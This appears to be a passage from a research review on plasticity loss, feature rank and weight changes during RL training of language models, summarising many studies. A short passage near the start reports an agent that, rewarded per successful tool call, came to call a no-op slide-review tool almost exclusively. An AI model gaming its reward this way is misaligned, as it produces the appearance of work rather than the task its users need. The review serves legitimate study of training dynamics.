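*Thinkless* (2025) trains a model to begin each response with a control token that selects short or long reasoning. Standard GRPO divides the gradient by the length of the response, so this token gets a weight of 1/50 in a 50-token response and 1/5,000 in a 5,000-token one. This imbalance could make the model collapse into a single mode. Giving the control token a separate weight prevented this.

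An agent can also settle on a single action because the reward favours it. *Learning to Present* (2026) trained an agent to make slides and gave it a small bonus for every successful tool call. One tool, which reviewed the slides without changing them, always reported success. The agent produced a usable checkpoint at step 200, but later in the 1,000-step run it called the review tool almost exclusively. The paper attributes this to the bonus and the lack of a KL penalty, among other things. Such behaviour is not evidence of a damaged network, because the agent has learned to do what was rewarded.

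### Failure to learn and loss of plasticity

Of these studies, only the one on entropy surges examined a language model's features directly, and it measured their similarity rather than their rank. The studies of template collapse and unlearnable problems measured gradients, while those of negative interference and broken tool calls relied on outputs. None of these signs alone measures plasticity. A model whose Pass@256 has fallen has lost access to solutions it once found, which is closer to forgetting than to plasticity loss. A model that only opens and closes tool calls earns no rewards, so it cannot improve through RL, but it might still learn quickly from supervised examples.

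Even a failure to learn can have a cause other than plasticity loss. Chen and colleagues studied mathematics problems that three small models initially solved less than 10 per cent of the time. Between 17 and 30 per cent of these problems stayed below that level throughout training, although the model occasionally solved them and received a reward. Ensuring that every group contained a correct attempt, loosening the clipping and removing the KL penalty did not help. Fine-tuning the smallest model on a larger model's correct solutions also failed on these problems, though it worked on others.

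Chen and colleagues conclude that the model represented the hard problems badly before RL began. In the initial model, the gradients of correct attempts at these problems had little in common with those for the rest of the data, so progress on the rest did not carry over. The correct attempts also tended to contain poor reasoning that reached the right answer by luck or by a shortcut. Training on another 20 billion tokens before RL made the gradients of hard problems more similar to the rest, which suggests that such flaws are easier to fix at that stage.

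A run can therefore stall because the remaining problems are ones the model could never learn. An experiment by Chen and colleagues comes close to the before-and-after comparison needed to test plasticity. They first trained a model without the unlearnable problems until it stopped improving, and then added them. Neither this model nor one that had seen the problems from the beginning could learn them, so the result cannot show whether the first stage of training had made the model worse at learning.

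## Does earlier training make a language model harder to train later?

Several groups have tested the plasticity of language models with probe tasks, as Lyle and colleagues did for DQN agents. These groups train saved copies of a model on the same new task, with the same training budget, and compare how well each copy learns. In most of these experiments, the earlier training was next-token prediction or SFT, so the results are more relevant to preparing a model for RL than to understanding what a long RL run does to it.

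### Learning a ninth language

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained GPT-style models on eight languages in turn: English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian. The models had 5 to 314 million parameters, not counting the embedding tables. They trained on 5 billion tokens of fresh text in each language before moving to the next, for up to 48 cycles. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and then discarded it, so the main model never saw Vietnamese. They also reset the optimiser before every language, so stale Adam averages cannot explain the results.

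The score is the area under the validation loss curve during the Vietnamese training, and a smaller area is better. If two copies both end at a loss of 2.6, the one that gets there earlier has the smaller area. The area also depends on where the curve starts, so a model whose earlier training helps with Vietnamese scores better even if it learns no faster. The researchers chose Vietnamese because it is unrelated to the other eight languages, which keeps this advantage small.

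At first, practice with other languages made most of the models better at learning Vietnamese. The area for the largest model shrank by more than 1.5 per cent. Eventually, though, the area began to grow again for every model. The researchers took the lowest point of each smoothed curve as the onset of plasticity loss and fitted a power law to the onsets:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.827

T is the number of 5-billion-token language blocks before the onset, and P is the number of parameters. The last column below shows the formula's result for each model.

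| Parameters (millions) | Measured onset (blocks) | Tokens at onset (billions) | Onset from the formula (blocks) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 6 | 30 | 4 |
| 12 | 6 | 30 | 9 |
| 27 | 16 | 80 | 19 |
| 39 | 18 | 90 | 25 |
| 53 | 54 | 270 | 32 |
| 83 | 54 | 270 | 46 |
| 106 | 62 | 310 | 56 |
| 314 | 118 | 590 | 138 |

Doubling the size of a model delays the onset of the decline by a factor of about 1.8, so larger models get fewer tokens per parameter before it begins, about 1,900 for the largest model and 6,100 for the smallest. Extrapolating the law gives an onset at 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and at about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. The second figure is a rough guess, since 7 billion is 22 times the size of the largest model tested and the law is far off for some of the models it was fitted to.

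The onset is also less alarming than its name suggests, because the model learns Vietnamese best at that point. The 27-million-parameter model reached its onset after 80 billion tokens, but its score did not become worse than after the first cycle until 320 billion. The changes are also small, and differences between the pretraining languages often hid the effect of plasticity loss. For the smallest model, pretraining on Russian instead of English just before the probe increased the area by 1.7 per cent. To reduce this noise, the researchers estimated the onsets only from probes that followed Chinese, German or Russian, which help about equally with Vietnamese.

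To test whether the switches between languages caused the decline, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained the three smallest models on an unchanging mixture of all eight. These models also became worse at learning Vietnamese, but the 27-million-parameter model fell below its first score after 475 billion tokens, rather than the 320 billion it took with switches. Abrupt switches therefore seem to speed up the loss but not to be necessary for it. This partly supports *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026), which argues that benchmarks with abrupt changes may exaggerate how severe plasticity loss is in practice. In an RL run, the data shift gradually as the policy changes, so the rate of loss might lie between these two cases.

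None of the usual internal signs explained the decline. At a threshold of 0.01, more than 95 per cent of the units in one layer of the 53-million-parameter model were dormant, as were nearly 80 per cent in one layer of the 106-million-parameter model. But the 12-million-parameter model lost more plasticity than either, and its share of dormant units did not rise after the fifth cycle, even as its score kept getting worse.

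Weight size was no better an explanation. In the 53-million-parameter model, the weights grew during the first seven cycles while the probe score improved. In the 106-million-parameter model, they shrank between the eighth and twentieth cycles, after the decline had begun. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also looked for attention heads that had come to focus on very few positions or to spread their attention almost evenly over the whole text. The narrowly focused heads became more common in the 53-million-parameter model and less common in the 106-million-parameter one. Similarly, in the earlier result for DQN agents, no single measure tracked plasticity in every setting.

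These measurements did not include feature rank. *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's effective rank, as a share of the maximum, fell from 0.74 to 0.58 over four rounds of SFT, while its score after a fixed amount of training on a later task fell from 71.0 to 60.7. The paper is weak evidence about RL because it covers only SFT and preference tuning, and its main table covers a single model family.

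### Overtrained base models

Longer pretraining reliably improves a base model, but the improvement does not always remain after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned public checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters, to follow instructions, using the best learning rate for each checkpoint. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was up to 3 per cent worse at following instructions than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It was also about 2 per cent worse on several standard benchmarks, roughly matching a version pretrained on only 1.5 trillion tokens. Models with 7 billion parameters showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

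Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues note that their scaling law is consistent with these results. The agreement is loose, however, because a fine-tuned model's benchmark scores reflect forgetting as well as plasticity.

Springer and colleagues tested this in much smaller models, of 15 to 90 million parameters, which they pretrained on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text. They gave each model its own complete learning-rate schedule because the public OLMo checkpoints came from different points in a single schedule, which could have distorted the comparison. Adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights did more damage to models with longer pretraining. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also worsened predictions on ordinary web text more in models with longer pretraining.

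They explain this with a two-layer linear network that learns the features of its data one after another, starting with the strongest. Learning a feature of strength σ reduces the network's error by σ², but it also gives noise in the weights one more direction in which to do harm. The error after adding noise therefore changes by

ΔL ≥ 2dγ² · σ − σ²

where d is the width of the network and γ is the standard deviation of the noise. If d is 100 and γ is 0.1, then 2dγ² is 2. Learning a feature of strength 3 can still reduce the error by up to 3, but learning one of strength 1 raises it by at least 1. Only weak features are left late in training, so beyond some point each new one costs more than it brings in. Smaller changes to the weights postpone this point, but they also limit what the model can learn from fine-tuning.

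Much of this is forgetting rather than plasticity loss. When the small models were fine-tuned on six tasks, with the learning rate tuned for each, long pretraining eventually worsened performance on the new task in two cases and predictions on web text in four. More generally, an update of a given size causes more forgetting in a heavily pretrained model.

Springer and colleagues left RL for future work. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) started RL from a series of pretraining checkpoints. The checkpoints that were more likely to solve a problem at least once in several attempts before RL were generally still more likely to do so afterwards. This gives no sign that better-trained checkpoints respond badly to RL, although it compares final scores and not the size of the gains.

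### A bottleneck at the output layer

Long training on one subject can also slow down learning in others. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, trace part of this effect to the output layer. When a model makes a wrong prediction, the error first appears as a vector g over the vocabulary, equal to the one-hot vector of the correct token minus the predicted probabilities. All earlier layers receive this error through the output weights W, so they can learn only from what W lets through. Ren and colleagues measure this for a task D as

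R_D = average of ‖Wᵀg‖² / ‖g‖²

Suppose a model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and the first one is correct. The error is then 0.5 for the first token and −0.5 for the second. Suppose also that the two tokens' output vectors have length 1 and start at right angles, and that earlier training turns them towards each other until their dot product is 0.9. The prediction is just as wrong as before, but the squared length of the gradient that reaches the earlier layers falls to a tenth, so the gradient is about a third as large. Adam would compensate if all gradients shrank equally, so this should do most harm where some tokens are affected more than others.

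To test the idea, Ren and colleagues trained models on about 100 million tokens of biomedical text from PubMed. Later checkpoints learned mathematics, coding and general question answering more slowly, and R_D fell for all three. Neither change occurred for further PubMed text. Restoring the output layer to its original values before the probe recovered a substantial part of the model's ability to learn the other tasks. Resetting the last four layers as well helped only modestly more. Across models, tasks and checkpoints, the drop in R_D had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the benefit of restoring the output layer.

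Unlike most work on plasticity in language models, this experiment changes the suspected cause and observes the effect. But the score was again the area under a loss curve, and the original model already knew some mathematics and coding. Part of the apparent slowdown could therefore be forgetting, and restoring the output layer could have brought back old knowledge as well as the ability to learn. A probe in a language the model had never seen would reduce this problem.

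The main PubMed run was also much shorter than the multilingual runs, where the decline began after tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. Narrow training may therefore reduce a model's plasticity much sooner than broad training does. That would matter for RL, which often trains on a few kinds of task, but Ren and colleagues did not use RL as the earlier stage.

### Too much SFT before RL

Most developers run SFT before RL. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when SFT goes on for too long. They trained EvoLM-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 100,000 mathematics examples and saved it after 2 and 32 passes over the data. They kept the learning rate constant and used no weight decay to make the effect of overtraining as visible as possible.

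The two checkpoints scored about the same on MATH-500, a standard mathematics test. The model trained for 2 passes solved 15.2 per cent of the problems, and the one trained for 32 solved 15.8 per cent. But the entropy of their next-token predictions was 0.184 after 2 passes and only 0.024 after 32, so the second model put almost all its probability on a single token at most positions. Extra attempts added 15.3 points to the first model's score and 11.2 to the second's.

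Liu and colleagues then trained both models with GRPO on the same problems with the same settings. The average score of the model with 2 passes across five mathematics tests and three tests in other subjects rose from 9.1 to 17.0. The model with 32 passes started higher, at 10.0, but reached 14.9. Its gradients were larger throughout RL, but its weights changed less.

Large gradients can still move the weights very little under Adam, because its steps depend more on how consistent the gradients are than on how large they are. A weight whose gradient is always 1 moves by about the full learning rate at each step, while one whose gradient alternates between 10 and −10 hardly moves. Liu and colleagues attribute the problem to a sharper loss surface, which would make such reversals common.

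It is less clear whether the network itself had become harder to train. Liu and colleagues define plasticity as the ability to improve through RL, but entropy collapse can also prevent that improvement. The large gradients suggest that a lack of varied attempts was not the only problem. Training both checkpoints on example answers for a new task would help separate the two explanations, because it does not require the model to explore.

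### Blending with the base model and resetting neurons

The same paper proposes a repair, called Rejuvenation, which takes place between SFT and RL. Its first step blends the weights of the overtrained model with those of the base model:

θ_blend = α · θ_SFT + (1 − α) · θ_base

With α = 0.5, each weight moves halfway back to its value before SFT. This halves the size of the change SFT made and keeps its direction.

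The second step resets the neurons that contribute most to the model's overconfidence. Liu and colleagues first compare the base model and the overtrained model on a set of example answers and select the positions where their entropies differ most. Many of these turn out to be logical connectives. For each selected token, they estimate how much each neuron adds to its score. For neurons that write directly into the sum from which the output layer computes the scores, the contribution is

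s_i = a_i · ⟨ W_i, d ⟩

where a_i is the neuron's activation, W_i its outgoing weights and d the direction that raises the token's score. A neuron with an activation of 2 and a dot product of 0.5 adds 1 to the score. Other neurons act only through later parts of the network, so the researchers approximate their contributions by multiplying the activation by its gradient. They then give the top 1 per cent of neurons for each selected token their base-model weights again. In the table below, the reweighted loss is an existing method that adjusts SFT from the start to limit overconfidence.

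| EvoLM-4B at the start of RL | Mathematics, before → after RL | Other subjects, before → after RL | All tests, before → after RL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 passes of SFT | 10.8 → 20.0 | 7.4 → 14.1 | 9.1 → 17.0 |
| 32 passes of SFT | 11.8 → 17.5 | 8.3 → 12.2 | 10.0 → 14.9 |
| 32 passes with a reweighted loss | 11.7 → 18.3 | 5.4 → 12.1 | 8.5 → 15.2 |
| 32 passes, then Rejuvenation | 8.1 → 19.7 | 2.8 → 15.3 | 5.4 → 17.5 |

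The repair roughly halves the overtrained model's score before RL, but after RL the model scores 2.6 points higher than it would have without the repair. The final scores are a better guide than the 12.1-point gain, which is large partly because the repaired model starts so low. Blending alone brought the final score to 17.0, the same as the model with 2 passes, and the reset added only half a point. Most of the benefit therefore comes from undoing part of the SFT, and stopping earlier would have worked about as well. The repair is still useful when a developer has the base model and an overtrained checkpoint but no earlier checkpoint.

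Both steps work best at moderate settings. With blending alone, keeping 60 per cent of the SFT changes instead of 50 lowered the final score from 17.0 to 15.8. Resetting 4 per cent of neurons per token instead of 1 lowered the score from 17.5 to 15.6. The repair slightly raised the average score of the model trained for 2 passes, from 17.0 to 17.6, but that model got worse at mathematics and better at other subjects.

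The results for agents are mixed. Liu and colleagues used RL to train Qwen3-8B on the retail tasks in τ-bench, where the agent handles requests by calling tools and talking to a simulated customer. The overtrained model then succeeded on 70.3 per cent of retail tasks, compared with 78.3 per cent for the moderately trained model and 77.0 per cent for the repaired one. On airline tasks, which were not used in RL, the overtrained model did best, with 19.9 per cent, compared with 16.1 per cent for the moderately trained model and 17.5 per cent for the repaired one. The paper describes a recovery on both kinds of task, but its figures support this only for retail.

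### When RL comes first

*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) used RL as the earlier stage. The design comes from animal experiments in which two dogs received the same electric shocks but only one could end them by pressing a panel. Schulz used identical copies of the language model Qwen3-0.6B instead of dogs and trained only part of each copy's last four layers.

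The copies played a game in which the model answers A or B twice. They had already learned to answer B and then A. One copy in each pair received a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 for this sequence and 0.1 for any other. Its twin received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Each copy also received a small penalty for starting with B, to represent the dogs' effort in pressing the panel. RL lasted 64 updates with eight plays each.

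Schulz then reset the optimiser and trained both copies on a similar game with new answer tokens, using each of the four possible sequences in turn as the target. Schulz measured learning as the average score during this training minus the starting score. By this measure, the copies whose rewards had depended on their answers gained 4.02 points more than their twins (95 per cent interval 2.76 to 5.16), and the difference was positive in all eight pairs. Both groups reached nearly the same score after 16 updates, so the earlier RL affected how quickly they learned but not their final score.

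When the target was the same answer twice, the faster learners began slightly behind their twins but were about 10 to 12 percentage points ahead after four updates, so they were not simply better at the new game from the start. The advantage averaged 3.02 points in eight more starting models and 3.90 points in four versions of the larger Qwen3-1.7B.

This comparison alone cannot show whether meaningful rewards helped one copy or meaningless rewards harmed the other, so Schulz added reference copies that did no RL. During the first stage, every copy practised a second game from supervised examples, and the reference copies did only this. If meaningless rewards damaged plasticity, the copies that received them should have learned more slowly than the reference copies. Instead, they gained 0.56 points more, with an interval from −0.22 to 1.50. The copies with meaningful rewards gained 3.81 points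 more than the reference copies, with an interval from 3.29 to 4.34. The difference between the two RL groups therefore came mostly from the benefit of meaningful rewards, and meaningless rewards did little harm.

Much of this benefit may come from practice. Copies with meaningful rewards produced the rewarded sequence in almost every play, while their counterparts mostly learned to avoid the penalty. When Schulz trained further copies on the same answers without the rewards, they gained 3.35 points over the reference copies, most of the 3.81-point benefit.

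A second experiment removed this difference by fixing all the answers in advance. Both copies in a pair trained on the same answers and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards followed a rule. That copy later learned a different game, with three answers in a row and three options for each, faster than the other copy. Its advantage was 8.67 points, with an interval from 7.71 to 9.45, and it was ahead in all 16 pairs. The experiment had no reference copies, so it does not show how much of the advantage came from a benefit to one copy and how much from harm to the other.

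Schulz also found that a model's starting answers did little to predict how quickly it would learn. Before the new training began, a linear approximation based on each copy's weights predicted the advantage well, but one that used only the differences in their starting answers predicted almost none of it. If this also holds for large models, two checkpoints with the same benchmark scores could respond quite differently to further training. Schulz suggests that a noisy grader might also slow later learning because its rewards depend less on what the model does, but this is only a hypothesis so far.

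These experiments show that RL does not automatically reduce plasticity. They cannot rule out that long RL does, because each copy was updated only 64 times and played about 500 short games. In the multilingual experiments, earlier training also helped most of the models at first and did harm only later.

### Longer RL runs

No one seems to have published a study that trains copies of a language model with RL for different lengths of time and then compares how well they learn a new task. The closest studies each leave out one of these two steps.

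*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) describes a 14-billion-parameter model that first learned by RL to reason about the next token. Later RL on problems with checkable answers raised its score from 56.3 to 58.3 per cent. The same model without the first stage rose from 51.2 to 52.7 per cent. The first round of RL evidently did not prevent further improvement, but the test had only 200 questions, so a gain of 2 points is about four questions. The comparison also covers only one length of first-stage training.

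*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) extended GRPO training on hard mathematics problems from 512 to 2,048 steps. The results suggest that a model can still acquire new abilities during the longer run, but that it forgets how to solve easier problems as it does so. Its average score could therefore fall even while it is still learning. But the model kept training on the same kind of problem, so the experiments did not compare how well earlier and later checkpoints learn a new task.

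*Simple Recipe Works* (2026) used RL to train models that turn images and instructions into robot movements on 30 tasks, one after another. Sequential training worked well even without special measures to protect earlier skills. This is hard to reconcile with a rapid loss of plasticity, at least in those models. A slower loss could go unnoticed, because a model may need more and more training for each task and still learn all 30. A probe with a fixed training budget would reveal this. For language models, it would be best to run the probe with supervised examples as well as with RL, to distinguish plasticity loss from entropy collapse.

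## Does RL change the weights of a language model enough to damage its features?

RL usually changes a language model's pretrained weights very little, whereas the small networks that lost plasticity mostly started from random weights and changed a great deal during training. This difference is the best reason to doubt that findings from game-playing agents apply directly to language models.

*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared public models before and after RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers. RLVR left between 36 and 92 per cent of the stored weights exactly the same, compared with 0.6 to 18.8 per cent for supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

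The share of weights that training leaves unchanged depends on what counts as a change. In *Sparsity Curse*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) ignored changes below 0.00001, which raised the unchanged share in one RL-trained model from 54 to 77 per cent. By the same measure, SFT left 60 per cent of one model's weights unchanged, so sparse changes are not unique to RL.

The share of unchanged weights also falls as training goes on. Wu and colleagues found this in a series of PPO checkpoints, and the figures from Zhu and colleagues fit this pattern. Two versions of a model with an unusually long RL run kept 36 and 38 per cent of their weights unchanged, while three other models from the same starting point kept 46 to 54 per cent unchanged.

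### Singular values and rotation

Any weight matrix W is a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁ u₁ v₁ᵀ + σ₂ u₂ v₂ᵀ + …

The layer maps the part of its input along direction v_k to direction u_k and scales it by the singular value σ_k. If many singular values shrank towards zero, the layer would pass on fewer directions, and the features after it could collapse. Training can also rotate the directions themselves. Principal angles measure how far the space spanned by the leading directions has turned. They are all 0 degrees if the space is unchanged, and at least one is 90 degrees if part of the new space is perpendicular to the original.

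Zhu and colleagues found that RLVR barely changed the singular values of the weight matrices and turned their leading directions only slightly, even in a model trained for more than 3,000 RL steps. SFT changed both much more. Six agents trained with RL for tasks such as web research, programming and shopping showed the same stability as the reasoning models.

A follow-up, *ISO* (Zhu, Cong and colleagues, 2026), found that after more than 3,000 updates the singular values had changed by about 0.01 per cent of the weights' norm, which was 3 per cent of the total change in the weights. The weights had therefore moved by only around 0.3 per cent of their norm. Their norm can't have grown by more than that, so the effective learning rate had barely fallen. This makes weight growth, one cause of plasticity loss in small networks, very unlikely to cause it here.

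RL preserved the singular values only about as well as a random change of the same size would have. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix can change in a million independent directions, and only 1,000 of these alter the singular values to first order. On average, a random change has a thousandth of its squared length in those 1,000 directions, or about 3.2 per cent of its length. *ISO* reports that RL's share of squared length in such directions was 1.02 to 1.35 times the random share, depending on the type of matrix. For the SFT stage before it, the share was 89 to 1,364 times the random one. RL therefore seems to preserve the singular values mainly because its changes are small and do not favour the directions that alter them.

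### Small steps, geometry and rounding

Zhu and colleagues explain the pattern in three parts. One is that each RL update changes the policy only slightly, because it reweights answers the model already produces. If the KL divergence between the old and new policies is at most K, the change in the weights satisfies approximately

‖Δ‖ ≤ √( 2K / μ )

where μ is the lowest curvature among the directions the update uses, meaning how sharply the policy responds to a change in the weights. This limit covers one small step, and thousands of steps could add up to a large change. It also assumes that the policy really stays close, which clipping alone does not ensure.

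The geometry of the pretrained weights then influences which weights RL changes. A small step in some directions alters the outputs a great deal, so an update that barely changes the policy has to go mostly in directions that affect the outputs less. To test this, Zhu and colleagues trained only weights that were small or contributed little to the strongest singular directions. Training this selection, about 70 per cent of the weights, closely matched a full RL run. Training only the half that contributed most to those directions worked much worse.

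They also rotated the weights inside some layers in a way that left the model's outputs unchanged. RL then changed different positions in those layers, which overlapped with the positions changed in an ordinary run no more than chance would predict. This is good evidence that the arrangement of the weights matters. But the rotation also changes which individual weights are small, so the experiment does not separate the effect of geometry from that of rounding. Under the geometric account, we would also expect RL to avoid changing the singular values, but the calibration in *ISO* found no strong tendency to do so.

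Rounding hides many of the weight changes. Models usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. Around 0.02, the gap is about 0.00012, so a weight there must move by about 0.00006 before its stored value changes. With Adam and a learning rate of 0.000001, that takes around 60 steps in the same direction. A weight near 0.001 needs only about four. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity of the updates disappeared.

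Many training programs keep a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, where small updates add up until they are large enough to change the 16-bit version. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) tested SFT and preference training of a small Qwen model without this copy. Rounding cancelled the small updates each time, and between 36 and 99 per cent of the weights never changed. An unchanged weight may therefore have received many updates that were too small to store.

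### Same positions, different updates

Separate RL runs tend to change the same weights. Zhu and colleagues compared five runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data and algorithms. In the layers they examined, two runs shared 55 to 60 per cent of the weights that either had changed, compared with 37 to 47 per cent expected by chance. Yet when Wu and colleagues compared two pairs of RL-trained models, the updates were almost perpendicular in nearly every layer.

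These results are compatible because two updates can change the same weights in different directions. Suppose one run changes four weights by +1, +1, −1 and −1, and another changes them by +1, −1, +1 and −1. The dot product is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, so the updates are at right angles. Both runs start from the same weights, so rounding hides changes in the same places. The signs and sizes of the changes depend more on the data and on which answers each model happens to sample.

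Nearly perpendicular updates are not a sign of damage, because unrelated updates are nearly perpendicular by default. Two random changes to a matrix with a million entries typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.001 in magnitude. Wu and colleagues argue that nearly perpendicular updates make RL-trained models hard to merge, and in their tests merging two 7-billion-parameter models lowered accuracy on grade-school maths problems. In *ISO*, however, simply adding the updates of three RL specialists in coding, tool use and memory gave an average score of 61.9, compared with 60.8 for the best single specialist.

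Two updates can also respond to the same inputs without interfering much. *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* (Xu, Yu et al., 2026) trained agents on ALFWorld's household tasks. One RL stage taught them to predict the environment's responses, and another taught them to complete tasks. The two updates used similar input directions, the v_k above, but nearly perpendicular output directions, the u_k. Removing the prediction stage's 500 leading output directions from the task update did not lower success. Agents that went through both stages completed 81.8 per cent of unfamiliar tasks, against 71.9 per cent with task training alone, so the first round of RL had not made the second ineffective.

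### What "rank" refers to

Papers on RL use the word "rank" for several matrices. The rank of the weights limits how many directions a layer can pass on, while feature rank also depends on the inputs. For example, a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs that passes its input through unchanged has weights of rank 1,000, but if all the inputs in a batch point the same way, the feature rank is 1. A small rank-1 update to this layer, which involves only one input direction and one output direction, leaves the rank of the weights at 1,000.

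"The rank of the update" can refer to the final change in a weight matrix or to the path the matrix takes during training. *ISO* examines the weights themselves, but *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) examines the final change in each weight matrix. That change had one large singular value, but the many small ones together held almost all of its squared length. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) examines the path that each matrix takes over 500 training steps. A rank-1 version of this path, which is a straight line, preserved nearly all of the improvement in mathematics. The two findings are compatible because a straight path can still lead to a change of high rank, but neither paper measures the features.

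An adapter adds another kind of rank, which the engineer chooses. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains an update ΔW = BA, where B has r columns and A has r rows. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, r = 8 means training 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. The rank of the update cannot exceed r, but its effective rank can be much lower.

In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on hard mathematics problems and varied the adapter rank r. Accuracy was 79.3 per cent at r = 1 and 73.1 per cent at r = 64, but only 4.7 per cent at r = 128 and 2.3 per cent at r = 256. They call this drop in accuracy "rank collapse", but the failed update at r = 256 had a higher effective rank (18.0) than the successful one at r = 8 (4.7). With larger batches, the high-rank adapters stayed near zero accuracy throughout, so those runs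 never learned the task.

The failure also depends on the training recipe. Kazakov and Javat used the same learning rate for every r and made a single pass over the data. They note that another group saw no collapse at r = 128 with the same base model. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) uses "rank collapse" for another quantity, the rank of GRPO's gradient. None of these results is evidence of the feature collapse seen in Atari agents.

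### Small changes with large effects

A small change in the weights can still alter behaviour a great deal. Shiromani measured this with a quantity called leverage:

leverage = (shift in outputs from the update) / (shift from a random change of the same size)

In released Olmo-3 and Tülu-3 models, RL had moved the weights by roughly 0.1 per cent of their norm. By an estimate that applies to small changes, this shifted the next-token distributions, measured by KL divergence, about 400 to 1,500 times as much as a random change of the same size would. Because the shift grows with the square of the change, a random change would have to be about 20 to 39 times as large to have the same effect.

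SFT on the Olmo-3 models moved the weights by about 15 per cent, with a leverage of only about 5. The leverage of SFT falls as the weights move further, which explains much of the difference from RL. At equal distances, the RL updates had 1.2 to 4.5 times the leverage of SFT updates to a different 7-billion-parameter model. Both RL updates and small SFT updates are therefore far from random.

The feature rank can also change while the singular values of every layer stay the same. Consider two linear layers, each with singular values 1 and 0.1, and inputs that vary equally in both directions. If each layer's strong direction lines up with the other's weak one, the final features have a variance of 0.01 in both directions and an effective rank of 2. If the strong directions line up with each other instead, the variances are 1 and 0.0001, and the effective rank falls to 1.001. Moving from the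 first case to the second requires the singular directions to turn by 90 degrees, far more than Zhu and colleagues observed in the leading directions, but smaller turns could add up across the dozens of layers in a language model.

*ISO* restored the original singular values of an RL-trained model but kept its new singular directions, and most of the improvement from RL remained. Putting the RL-trained model's singular values into the original model brought no comparable gain. Checking only the singular values would therefore miss most of what RL taught the model, and could miss damage in the same way.

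### Feature rank in a web agent

Few papers directly measure feature rank during RL on language models. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO* (Gan, Cai et al., 2026) does so for agents based on Qwen3-VL, trained on simple web tasks such as clicking buttons and filling in forms. It reports the effective rank of the activations near the end of the network, computed on up to 1,999 stored states.

Before RL, the 4-billion-parameter agent succeeded in 49.1 per cent of episodes, and its effective rank was about 9. GRPO with a learning rate of 0.00001 reduced success to 33.3 per cent and the rank to nearly 1, although the rank of earlier layers did not collapse. Doubling the learning rate reduced success to zero, but the rank stayed at least as high as before RL. This model's most likely next token differed from the original's in every stored state. An agent can therefore lose all useful behaviour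 without a drop in effective rank.

To locate the damage, Gan and colleagues restored one group of weights at a time to its values before RL. On tasks that the original agent solved only some of the time, the agent with collapsed rank succeeded in 11 per cent of episodes. Restoring the attention layers raised this to 37 per cent and restoring the feed-forward layers to 40 per cent, at or slightly above the original level. Restoring the embeddings, which had changed the most, raised it only to about 14 per cent. The size of a weight change was therefore a poor guide to the harm it did. The experiment shows which weights caused the failure, but it does not show that low rank was the reason.

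In the 8-billion-parameter model, the rank also fell, to about 2, but 78 to 95 per cent of the most likely next tokens stayed the same. Gan and colleagues conclude that the larger model's rank can collapse without changing its predictions. That conclusion may be too strong, because at the low end of this range more than one in five predictions changed, which could matter over a whole task.

Effective rank can also fall without any loss of information. Ten directions with equal variance have an effective rank of 10. If the variance of one direction grows to 1,000 times its original value, the effective rank falls to 1.07, even though the other nine are unchanged and still carry the same information. This might be why the larger model kept most of its predictions.

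The smaller agent's rank collapsed at a learning rate ten times the one Zhu and colleagues used in their own RL runs. At the highest rate, a KL penalty with β = 0.05 kept success at its original level. These experiments show that GRPO can collapse the feature rank of a language model when its steps are too large. They don't show whether thousands of steps at an ordinary learning rate can do the same. Finding out would require measuring the features throughout such a run.

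## What has kept the longest RL runs of language models improving?

The longest published RL runs of language models last thousands of steps, and several stalled partway through. Their developers seldom measured features or plasticity, but they recorded what made stalled runs improve again, and this helps narrow down why the runs had stalled.

### NVIDIA's eight runs

NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed accounts of a long run. It used about 16,000 GPU-hours to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that could already reason step by step. The 136,000 prompts covered mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The algorithm was a variant of GRPO with 16 attempts per prompt and a KL penalty with β = 0.0001, which is 1/400 of the value in *DeepSeekMath*.

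The training consisted of eight successive runs, and the researchers intervened whenever one got into trouble.

| Run | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start without the instruction-following prompts | Scores rose, then became unstable and fell |
| 2 | Hard reset, same settings | Scores rose again |
| 3 | Instruction-following prompts added | Answers suddenly grew longer because the model repeated itself and failed to stop |
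| 4–5 | Penalty for answers that did not end properly | Answers became somewhat shorter, and progress levelled off |
| 6–7 | 32 attempts per prompt, two hard resets | Scores and answer lengths rose again |
| 8 | Context doubled to 16,000 tokens, back to 16 attempts | Small gains on hard mathematics, larger ones elsewhere |

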